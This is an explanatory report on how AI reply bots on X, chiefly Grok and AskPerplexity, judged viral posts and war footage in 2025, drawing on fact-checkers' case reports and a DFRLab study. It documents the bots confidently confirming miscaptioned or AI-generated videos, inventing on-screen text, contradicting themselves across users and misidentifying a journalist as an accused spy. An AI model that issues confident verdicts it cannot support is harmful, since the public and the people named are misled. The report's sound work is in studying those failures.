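# Chatbots that answer "is this true?" on X: how they judged viral posts and where they went wrong

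## How a tagged chatbot produces a verdict on X

A reply bot is an AI chatbot with its own account on a social platform that answers publicly when a user tags it. The best known on X (formerly Twitter) is Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Another is AskPerplexity, from the AI search company Perplexity. People tag these accounts for jokes, translations and background information, and often to check a post. A user writes "@grok is this true?" under a post (the queried post), and the bot replies with a verdict that everyone in the thread can read. The bot may judge the post true, false or mixed, or decline to give a verdict. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classed 17.8% of requests to Grok in the spring of 2025 as verification. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found 21.7% for August to November 2025.

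An exchange from 8 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, is typical in form. A video was circulating on X with the claim that it showed the port of Karachi after an attack by the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant, and some users asked Grok whether it was authentic. Grok replied that the video "likely shows the aftermath of Indian missile strikes in Pakistan", named Bahawalpur and Muridke, both far inland, and added that the scene matched news reports. It also advised caution because one frame with a "DUNKIN" sign might be unrelated. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced the footage to Philadelphia, where a plane had crashed on 31 January. The video was thus miscaptioned footage (real pictures presented with the wrong place, date or event). Although Grok placed the scene inland instead of at the port, it still treated the video as footage of the war, so its answer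 was a false confirmation, a verdict that a miscaptioned post is true.

Other requests are much easier. A simple web search would have settled one from November 2025, when a cricket account posted that VVS Laxman could take over as coach of India's Test team. Several users asked Grok about the post, and Alt News judged Grok's answer correct.

### The bots and who can use them

xAI began previewing Grok in November 2023, at first only to selected paying subscribers of X, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Grok (chatbot)*. DW's *Fact check* (2025) dates its opening to all non-paying users to December 2024. The free version had limits: Neowin's *You no longer need an X Premium account to chat with Grok* reported ten messages every two hours, for accounts at least seven days old. This was still a private chat between one user and the bot.

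Tagging followed on 7 March 2025, the date Bobek and colleagues give for Grok's integration into X. The German technology site heise tested it the same day. Grok had explained that a user could continue a public conversation by replying without a second tag, but in the test described in heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, Grok did not answer such a reply. Journalists often ask Grok how it works and print the answer, and this test suggests that such answers can be wrong. Mei and colleagues write that the @grok feature opened to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. That date is hard to reconcile with replies collected from March onwards, so August more likely marks a change in the limits than the start of the feature.

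AskPerplexity was active by March 2025. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* describes Indian users tagging both it and Grok under the same posts that month. It is unclear whether AskPerplexity still answers in October 2026.

Grok replies to users who tag it, though not to everyone all the time. In March 2026, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, Grok stopped answering questions that non-paying users asked in posts and told them that "Ask Grok" was for Premium and Premium+ subscribers. Clubic's *X désactive une fonction vraiment utile contre la désinformation* reported the same message, and its confirmation also came from Grok. The rule seems to have loosened by October. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) states that X limits responses to Premium subscribers when demand is high, and that no such restriction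 applied in January and February, when users posted the requests in its sample.

xAI itself has since become part of Musk's SpaceX and now trades as SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. Its newest price list, in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), offers a free plan with limited daily access to Grok, which Godwin (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Grok*, calls "pretty limited", and paid plans from $8 a month. The list does not mention answers in public threads. (The "Grok Bot" that it advertises is a separate product, a set of AI agents for work.)

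On X, users can bring a chatbot into any thread by tagging it. Assistants on other platforms, such as Meta AI on Instagram, mostly talk with one user in private, so Bobek and colleagues treat X as a distinct case.

### From the tag to the answer

Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that prompted it over three months in 2025. xAI has not disclosed the exact usage limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unanswered request hit a limit, failed for technical reasons or was refused.

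When the bot does answer, a language model writes the reply from the text it is given. Part of that text is the system prompt, standing instructions from the developer that precede the user's message. In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt after an unauthorised change had made the bot bring up South African politics under unrelated posts. The Verge reported the release in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The collection is still online, and SpaceXAI says it holds the prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot. It is useful but incomplete. In July 2025, the company blamed a run of antisemitic replies on a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the published history and did not find it. He noted that xAI was updating the files by hand and urged the company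 to automate the process.

Judging by the company's July 2025 explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the bot receives the queried post, the user's question and at least some of the earlier conversation together. The company had instructed the bot not to repeat information already present in the original post, which makes sense only if the model has that post. It had also instructed the bot to follow the tone and context of the user, and found that this made the bot "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread".

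The wording of the question therefore affects the answer. The Quint examined a March 2025 post in which a television editor used a national survey to compare schooling in two Indian states, Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok endorsed the comparison, and Perplexity did too at first. Another user then asked Perplexity about the same post in different words and got a different response. A third user's more detailed prompt produced the caveat that a direct comparison of the two states might mislead.

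Retrieval is the step in which a chatbot searches the web or X and adds what it finds to the text it answers from. In the prompt it published in May 2025, xAI told the model to treat the results in "the response above" as a first-pass internet search and not as its own beliefs. This suggests that one pass searches and writes a draft, and a second turns the draft into a post. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took over more of the searching. xAI states that it trained Grok 4 by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts) to choose its own search queries, and that the model can search X by keyword and by meaning. These statements describe what Grok 4 can do, but the number of searches it runs for a single tagged reply is not public.

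Access to X gives the bot new material within minutes of an event, but during a war much of that material is false. Alt News points out that if a false caption has spread widely, a search for the event returns it many times. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates fact-checking at the European Digital Media Observatory, told DW that when a chatbot's sources are untrustworthy, its answers most likely will be too.

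Little public information exists on how Grok's reply bot handles pictures and video. xAI says that Grok can "even view media" to improve its answers. The Grok 4 chat assistant's prompt, which Willison posted on GitHub as simonw (2025), lists the ability to analyse X posts, their links and images that a user uploads, but the reply bot has a separate prompt. An unofficial compilation, Prompt Master's *xAI Grok System Prompts*, includes tools for fetching a thread, viewing an image and viewing a video on X. xAI has not disclosed whether the reply bot uses such tools on every video it is asked about, or how much of a clip reaches the model.

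Even with full access, a model may not be able to establish a picture's provenance (where, when and by whom it was first made and published) just by viewing it. A model that views the Philadelphia clip can describe fire, debris and a shop sign. To learn that the clip is three months old, it has to find an earlier copy, but the searches xAI describes, by keyword and by meaning, find text that matches a description. In May 2025, a search for explosions in Pakistan would have returned a lot of matching text.

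In its May 2025 prompt, xAI told the model to reply in at most 750 characters, in the language of the question, without formatting and without mentioning that the text was a reply. It also told the model to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to express uncertainty when it was unsure. By July the instructions included "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", one of the lines the company later blamed for the hateful output.

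The short reply leaves out most of the search. Wack and Warren had a language model classify Grok's answers from early 2026 by the evidence they offered. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% gave a verdict without any evidence. Readers who wanted to check the roughly 70% of answers without a named source or link had to find the evidence themselves.

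The chatbot's answer typically appears within seconds, so nobody has time to review it first. Human reviewers work earlier in the process. xAI's "About Grok" page, as quoted by Alt News, mentions "AI Tutors" who review and curate training data. Correcting a wrong verdict depends on somebody noticing it. In July 2025, Grok said a video of a driver ramming a scooter came from Bhadohi, Uttar Pradesh. An Alt News journalist replied that it had happened in Jammu and attached the police statement, and Grok then gave the right location in a further reply.

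No published prompt is known for AskPerplexity. The account presumably works like Perplexity's main product, a search engine that composes answers from web results.

### What a human fact-checker does with a war video

A fact-checker who receives the same clip tries to find out where the footage came from rather than judging whether the event is plausible.

The checker usually starts with a reverse image search, submitting several still frames from the video to search engines that look for visually similar pictures. If a copy turns up from before the supposed event, the video can't show that event, even if other details remain unknown. This step alone identifies much recycled footage. It fails when the clip is new, when someone has cropped or mirrored it, or when the earlier copy is on a platform that the engines don't index.

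The checker next narrows down the location using shop signs, number plates, road markings and the shape of a roof or a minaret, then compares the frame with satellite pictures and street-level photographs until the details match. The "DUNKIN" sign that Grok cited as a reason for caution would have been a starting point, since it limits the search to streets where that doughnut chain has a shop. The checker works out the date in a similar way, from shadows, weather records, the state of nearby buildings and the time of the earliest upload.

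Finally, the checker contacts the person who first uploaded the video, who may still have the original file, as well as witnesses, local reporters, and the police or the army. Such sources can lie, especially in a war, so checkers look for agreement between independent accounts. The findings can be very specific. In September 2025, X users spread a video of a man removing a manhole cover in Mumbai, claiming he was an illegal immigrant from Bangladesh. Alt News established the man's name, his home district and the neighbourhood where the theft took place, and confirmed that he had been arrested. Grok had said the same video showed a fatal road-rage attack that took place elsewhere in the city a year earlier.

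Alt News insists that reasoning about the claim comes first in this procedure and that technical tools come late. The procedure is slow and may end without a verdict. A professional desk can publish that it could not verify a video, usually after the video has circulated widely.

### How a Community Note comes about

X has a second system for judging posts, called Community Notes, in which users write and rate short corrections. X displays a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Wack and Warren describe a process in which any user who meets the enrolment threshold can write a note. The writer classifies the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources. Other contributors then rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful".

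A simple majority does not decide, because then the larger political camp would win every time. The scoring program, which Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, instead uses matrix factorisation, a technique that explains a large table of ratings through a few hidden quantities. In its basic form it predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint that the program infers from past ratings. If only people at one end of the scale like a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for its good ratings. The term i_n is the approval that shared viewpoint cannot explain, and it rises only when people at both ends rate the note well. A note earns the status "Helpful" when i_n passes a threshold.

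This process requires many people. The public data that Wack and Warren downloaded on 1 October 2026 contain 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings, or about 75 ratings per note. A reply bot posts its verdict without any ratings.

X also displays a Community Note only if it calls a post potentially misleading and has earned "Helpful" status. Other raters can see a note that calls a post accurate, but it does not appear under the post. Such notes could receive a status until March 2022, when X paused them after raters had often marked them unhelpful because the tweet did not need a note. X resumed rating them later that year, but without the "Helpful" status, which it says it plans to enable. For now, a user who doubts an accurate post can get public confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

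## Case reports from the India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025

An attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, killed 26 civilians on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor. Missile, drone and artillery attacks continued until the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pakistan restored access to X that month after a long ban, which made it easier for people in both countries to argue under the same posts.

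False posts appeared faster than anyone could check them. The Delhi-based fact-checker Uzair Rizvi recalled in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that he had examined about 70 by the end of the first day. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2025) published 101 fact-checks in May, 69 of them about the conflict, and found old and unrelated material in 64.4% of the 101. For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined 437 posts on X and found Community Notes on only 73, about one in six.

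Many users asked Grok instead. Fact-checkers later went through its replies and published the ones that were wrong.

### Old footage judged to show the war

India attacked the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, and an Indian air marshal named it among the targets at a press briefing on 11 May. Soon afterwards, X users shared a video of wrecked aircraft as footage of the base and called the damage "huge". *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, 2025), published by the news agency AFP on 2 June, reported that Grok had identified the footage as a missile strike on the base.

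The video shows Khartoum International Airport in Sudan, which the country's army and a paramilitary force had fought over. Alt News (2025) noted that the planes on the tarmac were passenger planes and that one had "Sudan" written on its tail. A reverse image search also found a copy posted on Instagram on 31 March, weeks before the Indian strike. BOOM (2025) found a longer version in which the name of a Sudanese airline, Tarco, appears on a building, and asked the open-source investigator Benjamin Strick to geolocate it. Strick confirmed the airport. The exact date of the damage remains uncertain, because the Instagram caption dates the destruction to May 2023, but Strick found that one of the wrecked planes was still intact in satellite imagery from 30 November 2024.

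AFP's second example from the conflict was footage of a burning building in Nepal, which Grok said was "likely" to show Pakistan's military response to the Indian strikes. AFP did not identify the post, but *Does This Video Show Buildings Burning in India Due To Pakistani Attacks?* (Anand, 2025), a fact-check for The Quint, probably covers it. One of the posts Anand checked had more than 400,000 views. It wished India good morning and used the name of Pakistan's 10 May operation as a hashtag. Anand searched for still frames from the video and found a news report of 28 March about deadly pro-monarchy protests in Nepal. Another report said the burnt building belonged to a herb-processing company in Kathmandu. Anand found the company on Google Maps and matched the site to the video.

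Chowdhury (2025), in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*, collected several more errors for BOOM. In one, Grok accepted that a video showed an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. The clip had circulated with the caption "Sialkot is done" and was supposedly filmed from a canal bridge. It shows a wildfire in Chile in February 2024, which BOOM identified by searching for frames from the video and finding a copy posted on 2 March that year. A correct answer was probably online long before anyone asked Grok. The Pakistani broadcaster Geo notes in *Viral clips falsely claim to show Indian airstrikes on Sialkot, Rawalpindi* that AFP's fact-checkers had traced what appears to be the same clip to Chile in 2024. Alt News (2025) also found users sharing a single old clip, again apparently from Chile, as either a Pakistani strike on Amritsar in India or an Indian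 strike on Sialkot.

Grok placed the footage of the Philadelphia plane crash in Bahawalpur and Muridke in one reply and at Karachi port in another. *When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025), an analysis for the Indian site NewsMeter, describes a post that presented the footage as an Indian naval strike on the port on 9 May. Grok accepted that location and cited Indian media reports, damage estimates and statements from the Karachi Port Trust.

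At least some of those sources existed. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by a think tank that monitors extremism and disinformation, found at least ten Indian news channels reporting an attack on the port. On 9 May, the port's X account posted that it had "sustained heavy damage following a strike by India", a post the port later blamed on a hacker. If Grok relied on that post, it had what looked like confirmation from the port itself. But none of this concerned the video, which somebody on X recognised quickly. One post with the crash footage, seen 2.9 million times, had a Community Note within 40 minutes.

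Dheeshma also describes a video shared by Kangana Ranaut, an Indian film actor and member of parliament, apparently as footage of the Indian strikes. Grok placed it in Bahawalpur because it matched the region's "sandy desert terrain". The video was actually filmed at the 2015 Knob Creek Machine Gun Shoot, a civilian event in Kentucky. Dheeshma does not explain how she traced it, so this case is harder to check than the Khartoum one.

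A user then objected that the Indian operation had involved no ground-to-ground fire. Grok agreed but still linked the video to the wrong event, writing that it "likely shows aerial strike aftermath". In the Jammu case of July 2025, by contrast, the journalist who corrected Grok had supplied the right location and a police statement. None of the fact-checkers reports that Grok identified the true origin of any of the May war clips after a challenge.

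In another reply, Grok relied on news reports of an event to judge whether a video showed it. On 7 May, an X user posted a clip with a Hindi caption claiming that the Indian army had shot down a Pakistani jet. Grok cited reports by two Indian outlets, India TV and Oneindia, that Pakistan had lost a JF-17 fighter, and wrote that the clip "likely depicts this event". It also noted that Pakistan had not confirmed the loss, and advised caution. Alt News found that the clip was unrelated to the conflict and thought it might come from a video game.

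Chowdhury reports a stronger case, in which Grok mistook a video game dogfight for real footage of the operation. On 8 May, an official Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from the game *Arma III*. ISD counted 2.4 million views and found that a Community Note took more than 20 hours to appear.

### Fabricated pictures and a mistaken identity

On 8 May, a video appeared in which Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the chief spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces, seemed to admit the loss of two JF-17s. When a user tagged Grok under a post sharing the video, Grok replied that it appeared to come from an official press conference about Operation Sindoor and added, "There is no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated." Grok also said the content matched official statements reported by outlets such as NDTV.

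The video was a deepfake. For BOOM's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, Chatterjee ran reverse image searches and found the original footage in a live broadcast of 27 December 2024, more than four months before the operation. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, then analysed the clip. His models classified the voice as AI-generated, and he found that the mouth movements did not match the sound. BOOM published this on 9 May, a day after Grok's reply, so Grok could not have cited it, but the December broadcast was already online. Alt News found that professional newsrooms had made the same mistake, publishing reports based on the video and then deleting them.

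Grok also misjudged fabricated material unrelated to the war. It called a video of a giant anaconda in the Amazon "genuine" and cited scientific expeditions as support. AFP's fact-checkers in Latin America found that the video was AI-generated and noted that many users were citing Grok's answer as evidence the video was real.

After police arrested Jyoti Rani Malhotra, an Indian travel YouTuber they accused of spying for Pakistan, posts on X shared two photographs that appeared to show her with the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi. Grok wrongly judged both to be genuine. *Viral Photos Of Rahul Gandhi With YouTuber Jyoti Malhotra Are Edited* (Alphonso, 2025) traced the originals and showed that somebody had pasted Malhotra's face over those of two other women. One original showed Gandhi with the politician Aditi Singh. The other showed him with a supporter on a march through Kerala, and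 he had posted it on his Facebook page in September 2022.

In the other case, the picture was authentic. It showed the film-maker Pooja Bhatt and the actor Alia Bhatt with the journalist Rana Ayyub, and a user asked Grok who the woman in the red dress was. On 22 May, Grok answered that the images "appear to be genuine, likely showing Jyoti Rani Malhotra", and described Malhotra's arrest, but added that the context was unclear. The woman was Ayyub, as Chowdhury pointed out. Because the photograph was authentic, this is not a false confirmation, unlike the case of the Gandhi photographs. It may be the more harmful error, though, since anyone who believed the answer would have taken a journalist for a woman accused of espionage.

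### Perplexity, and The Quint's comparison of the two bots

Published reports of Perplexity's errors during the conflict are rare. Dheeshma describes one, about an image that supposedly showed India's Udhampur air base in ruins. Perplexity told users that it showed a fire at a chemical factory in Rajasthan, but the image was AI-generated and showed no real place. Dheeshma treats this as a double failure, which seems a little harsh because Perplexity was right that the image did not show a destroyed air base. Its explanation was still wrong, and users who passed on the story of the factory fire spread a new falsehood.

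In about March 2025, before the conflict, The Quint compared Grok and Perplexity on political posts rather than war footage. Besides the dispute over school results in two Indian states, it looked at a post with more than 2.8 million views in which the comedian Kunal Kamra wrote that the activist Umar Khalid had spent four and a half years in jail "for quoting Gandhi". Police had arrested Khalid under an anti-terrorism law over an alleged conspiracy behind the 2020 Delhi riots, and the prosecution relies on a speech in which he called for non-violence. Grok called Kamra's claim "partly off", while Perplexity called it misinformation. Some users who tagged the bots got no answer.

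The Quint found the replies inaccurate and thought they leaned towards the allegations against Khalid. However, the post is a political jibe built on a real court case. Two careful human fact-checkers might also have disagreed on how to rate it, so it is a poor test of which bot was more accurate.

The contradictions within a single bot are better evidence. When a user asked Grok directly about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's education, it described a controversy and said two universities had been unable to confirm his degree. When another user asked why Modi read from a teleprompter despite being educated, Grok said he held a bachelor's and a master's degree in political science. Perplexity also contradicted itself about a list Grok had produced of influencers who spread fake news, disputing the list in one reply and agreeing with it in another.

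One of the people on that list, Rishi Bagree, then posted an apology that he said Grok had written to him. A Community Note explained that the letter came from a prompt asking for one, and Grok gave reasons why the letter was misleading. Bagree responded with a link to a post in which Grok did apologise to him. Users could thus get the same account to support either side of the dispute.

The Quint also found posts that the bots handled correctly. An old, shortened clip seems to show Rahul Gandhi promising farmers a machine that turns potatoes into gold, but in the full speech he attributes the promise to Modi. Both bots rejected the claim based on the short clip, and Grok cited The Quint's own fact-check. Both also handled an AI-generated picture of an enormous sword correctly. The Quint concluded that the bots' speed is most useful for claims that human fact-checkers have already investigated.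 This is plausible for famous hoaxes, but Grok apparently got the Chilean wildfire clip wrong a year after AFP had traced it, so an existing fact-check does not guarantee a correct answer.

The comparison does not show that either bot is clearly better. The Quint did not score the answers or ask both bots a fixed set of questions.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

A good case report records the wording and date of a chatbot's public reply and compares it with an answer that other people can check. The deepfake case meets this standard. Chowdhury quotes Grok's reply and links to an archived copy, while Chatterjee names the original broadcast and the expert who analysed the sound. Readers can also repeat the image search. The evidence for the video's origin is just as strong in AFP's Khartoum case, where two Indian sites established it separately. The record of Grok's answer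 is weaker because AFP paraphrases it, so readers can't tell how much doubt the reply expressed.

A few solid case reports are enough to show that Grok could misjudge war footage even when earlier copies were available, and that a confident reply from Grok doesn't settle where a video comes from.

The case reports cannot show how often Grok was wrong. Suppose users asked 10,000 questions and fact-checkers published ten errors. If those were the only errors, Grok failed on 0.1% of the questions. If fact-checkers found them by reading only twenty replies, the failure rate might be closer to 50%. None of the reports gives the number of questions or the number of replies its author read. Chopra and colleagues nevertheless write that chatbot answers are "often" full of misinformation. They support this partly with audits by the company NewsGuard, which are a different kind of evidence from case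 reports. Chowdhury is more careful and writes that many of Grok's checks during the conflict were accurate.

Fact-checkers look for failures because a correct reply about a recycled video, or a cautious one, gives them little to write about. ISD cites as a sign of the bot's limits a reply in which Grok said that the two sides' conflicting narratives made the situation complex. On some questions, that was a reasonable answer. India did not confirm until June that it had lost any fighter jets, so in May a firm verdict on its losses would have gone beyond the official record.

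The selection may also distort the pattern of errors. Leaving aside the video game dogfight, the reports describe seven pieces of war footage that Grok wrongly accepted, and six came with false claims of Indian success. Writing about the supposed strike on Karachi port, Dheeshma argues that Grok amplified the side with the louder media, which was India. That could explain the imbalance. But most of these cases come from Indian fact-checkers reading posts that circulated among Indian users, and these fact-checkers would probably have found more false claims of Indian victories even if Grok had treated both sides alike.

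Finally, each case usually documents one reply to one user. Grok placed the Philadelphia footage in different cities in two answers, and it may have answered other users correctly. To learn how Grok handled a clip, a researcher would have to collect all its replies about it, including the correct ones that nobody had a reason to publish.

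## The DFRLab study of Grok in the Israel–Iran war, June 2025

Israel launched a surprise attack on Iran's cities, nuclear sites and military command on 13 June 2025. Iran responded with missiles and drones, and the fighting lasted until 24 June. That day the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study of Grok's replies during the first days of the war. DFRLab took one viral post and counted Grok's replies to the users who asked about it, including the correct ones, whereas fact-checkers in the India–Pakistan conflict had mostly reported individual replies that were wrong.

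### What DFRLab collected and what it checked

The researchers used Meltwater Explore, a social media monitoring tool, to collect posts that Grok's account published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. Meltwater counted about 450,000, or more than 110,000 a day. More than 80% were in English and roughly 10% in Arabic. The collection left out Persian and Hebrew, the main languages of the two countries at war, so it provides little evidence of what Iranians and Israelis asked in their own languages.

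GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then helped identify posts about the conflict. The researchers told it to flag both direct references, such as a particular strike, and indirect ones, such as mentions of Hezbollah or Hamas or coded language about escalation. Nearly 130,000 posts remained. DFRLab does not report how often the model misclassified posts, and the broad instructions may have led it to include some that had little to do with the war.

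The researchers next used topic modelling, which groups texts by shared themes. The largest theme, with nearly half of the conflict posts, was misinformation and verification, which included Grok's comments on fake videos, old footage and unconfirmed claims. Other themes included the Israeli strikes and their targets, Iran's missiles, casualties, and diplomacy.

Half is much more than the roughly one in five requests to Grok in general that Bobek and colleagues and Mei and colleagues classified as verification. The comparison is loose because those two teams classified users' requests, while DFRLab sorted Grok's answers. Still, it makes sense that people ask "is this true?" more often during a war.

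DFRLab used the 130,000 posts to find out what Grok was talking about, but did not check the full set for accuracy. Its findings about errors come from a close reading of Grok's replies to a few popular posts. It gives the number of replies for two of those posts, 312 and "over 170", which together make up about 0.4% of 130,000. DFRLab does not explain how it chose the posts, and Grok probably had the most trouble with viral posts whose content was disputed.

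In the study's subtitle, DFRLab credits an analysis of over 100,000 posts with revealing Grok's "inaccurate and conflicting verifications", which is easy to misread. Jones went further in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot struggled to fact-check Israel-Iran war, report says*, writing for Euronews that the researchers had analysed 130,000 posts and found that they provided inaccurate and inconsistent information. She also put the share of posts about verification at around a third, although DFRLab's figure is nearly half. An NPR report, carried by MPR News as *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*, described the sample as posts by users who had tagged Grok, but DFRLab had collected Grok's own posts.

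### The airport video

The post that DFRLab examined most closely contained an AI-generated video of a ruined airport. In the 14-second clip, a camera passes over a terminal with collapsed jet bridges, burning wreckage and parked planes. An Arabic label reads "Tel Aviv", and a newscast-style voice speaks Azeri. The post reached 6.8 million views on X.

The man who posted the video told people to ask Grok about it. *Tel Aviv Airport destroyed in Iranian strike?* (Naik, 2025), a fact-check for the Indian site NewsMeter, quotes the caption of what appears to be the same post: "This is not AI, this is real TelAviv Airport, you can confirm with Grok". He also tagged Grok, which contradicted him and called the video "likely fabricated".

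That answer was visible in the thread, but other users still tagged Grok 353 times. It replied to 312 of those requests (88%), well above the 62% that Mei and colleagues measured later in the year. Grok switched between denying the destruction and confirming it, sometimes within the same minute. In one reply quoted by Jones, it wrote that the video "likely shows real damage at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport" and attributed the damage to a missile fired on 4 May by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. In another, it identified the scene as Mehrabad airport in Tehran after an Israeli strike. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut or Gaza.

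In some of these replies, Grok claimed that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, when the only text is the Arabic label for Tel Aviv. It invented a detail of the picture and then used that detail to work out the location. Most of its mistakes in the May conflict were of a different kind. When it linked the Philadelphia plane crash to Pakistan, for example, it attached real news to real pictures.

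Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. About 3% more confirmed damage but named an airport somewhere else, such as Tehran, Beirut or Gaza. These false confirmations totaled 34%, and most of them came from accepting the location on the label.

DFRLab does not say how many replies came before the note. Since 67 of the 312 replies cited the note, at most 245 came earlier, so the 31% of earlier replies that falsely confirmed the claim amount to at most about 76. The rest were not necessarily all correct, because DFRLab's chart groups replies that contradicted the claim with replies that offered some other explanation.

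The note changed Grok's answers almost at once. Grok began to cite it at 2:40 p.m. US Eastern time, one minute after the earliest screenshot that shows it. X does not record when a note first appears under a post, so the real delay could have been longer. Grok used the note 67 times in total as evidence that the video was not authentic.

This suggests that Grok can read a note attached to the post it is asked about, or find the note quickly by searching. It also means that many of Grok's correct answers about the video repeated a judgement that X users had already written and rated. Something similar seems to have happened in the Middle East war of 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

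Even with the note in place, Grok told some users that the footage appeared real. DFRLab gives no error rate for this period, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Human fact-checkers had an easier way to check the video. Naik searched for a frame from it and found it in an Instagram post of 27 May, more than two weeks before the war began. The British charity Full Fact found the same Instagram post, and so did the Indian site Newschecker, which had started from the X post with 6.8 million views. In *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2025) named the Instagram account and noted that it often posts AI-generated scenes, including wrecked fighter jets and destroyed skyscrapers.

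The date of the Instagram post rules out an Iranian strike in June, but not Grok's other explanation, the Houthi missile that landed near the main terminal in early May. To rule that out, a checker has to compare the video with the airport itself. Full Fact pointed out that the layout does not match Ben Gurion's and that the skyscrapers in the video are too close, since the real airport is some distance from the city. Naik and Newschecker also ran the video through Hive Moderation, which estimates whether content is AI-generated, and got scores of 80.4% and 83%. Those scores are weaker evidence than the earlier upload or the wrong skyline.

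DFRLab's count is the most informative record of how Grok treated a single wartime fake, but it covers only one post. Atkinson found several versions of the supposed airport damage on X and other platforms, and Grok may have been more or less accurate when replying to other copies.

### Fabricated videos of plausible events

DFRLab's next example was an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok told several users that the video appeared to be real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. DFRLab does not say how many replies it read or what share of them were wrong, so this example shows only that the error occurred more than once.

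The news reports of Iranian missiles hitting buildings in and around Tel Aviv were genuine, but, as in several of the May cases, they were not about the video. DFRLab concluded that access to accurate but incomplete reporting had led Grok to misjudge the footage. Better sources might not have helped, because even a perfect account of the strikes cannot prove that a particular clip shows one.

Some of the fakes in this war followed real events closely. One that Atkinson examined shows a missile hitting the roof of an apartment building in Bat Yam, just south of Tel Aviv. A missile did hit an apartment building there, but drone footage from the Israeli broadcaster Kan shows a clear impact on one side and little damage to the roof. The logo of Veo, Google's video generator, was visible in the corner of the fake until other users cropped it out. Atkinson does not report what Grok said about this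 clip, but a search would have confirmed the strike even though the video was fabricated.

BBC Verify found Grok making the same kind of mistake. Its article *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* describes an AI-generated video of an endless line of trucks carrying ballistic missiles out of a mountainside, while rocks move by themselves. Grok repeatedly replied that the video was real, citing outlets including Newsweek and Reuters, and ended several replies with "Check trusted news for clarity."

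Euronews's fact-checkers found three more AI-generated videos that Grok had accepted as real. Jones writes that Grok linked them to attacks on the Arak nuclear plant in Iran, the port of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute, a research centre in Israel. The fact-checkers also found two cases of miscaptioned footage. Grok said that a video of festival-goers in France showed Israelis fleeing to Egypt through the Taba border crossing, and that an explosion in Malaysia was an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv. These case reports have the same limits as those from May, but they show that Grok was still misidentifying real footage from elsewhere as well as accepting fabricated videos.

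NPR tried other companies' chatbots on pictures and videos that supposedly came from the war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from the current conflict, but then attributed it to other military operations. Claude said it could not tell whether the material was authentic. NPR does not say how many items it sent, so its results can't be used to rank the chatbots, but they do suggest that Grok was not the only one that had difficulty.

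*As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (Huo and Hagen, 2025) quotes Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had analysed the deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman in May, as saying that chatbots "aren't designed to analyze images for real versus fake". He uses them in his own work but double-checks the results. He said they are good at recognising objects, such as the building styles and types of car typical of a place. That can help locate a real photograph, but if the image is fabricated, it can produce a convincing location for something that never happened.

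Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that some users give a chatbot a picture and tell it to respond like a defence analyst. He said the results can be impressive and useful to an expert, but do not always help a novice.

### Questions about accounts and a missing general

Users also asked Grok who was behind the posts they were reading. Several accounts with official-sounding names became popular during the war, including Daily Iran Military, whose following on X grew from just over 700,000 on 13 June to 1.4 million on 19 June. BBC Verify found no obvious ties between that account and the authorities in Tehran, and said it was unclear who ran it and others like it. All of these accounts had blue ticks, which X once gave to accounts whose identity it had verified but now includes in its paid subscriptions.

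Grok told one user that Daily Iran Military was "the official account of Iran's military" and another that it was not. The account's profile carried the label "Commentary account", which would have pointed Grok to the second answer, which was correct.

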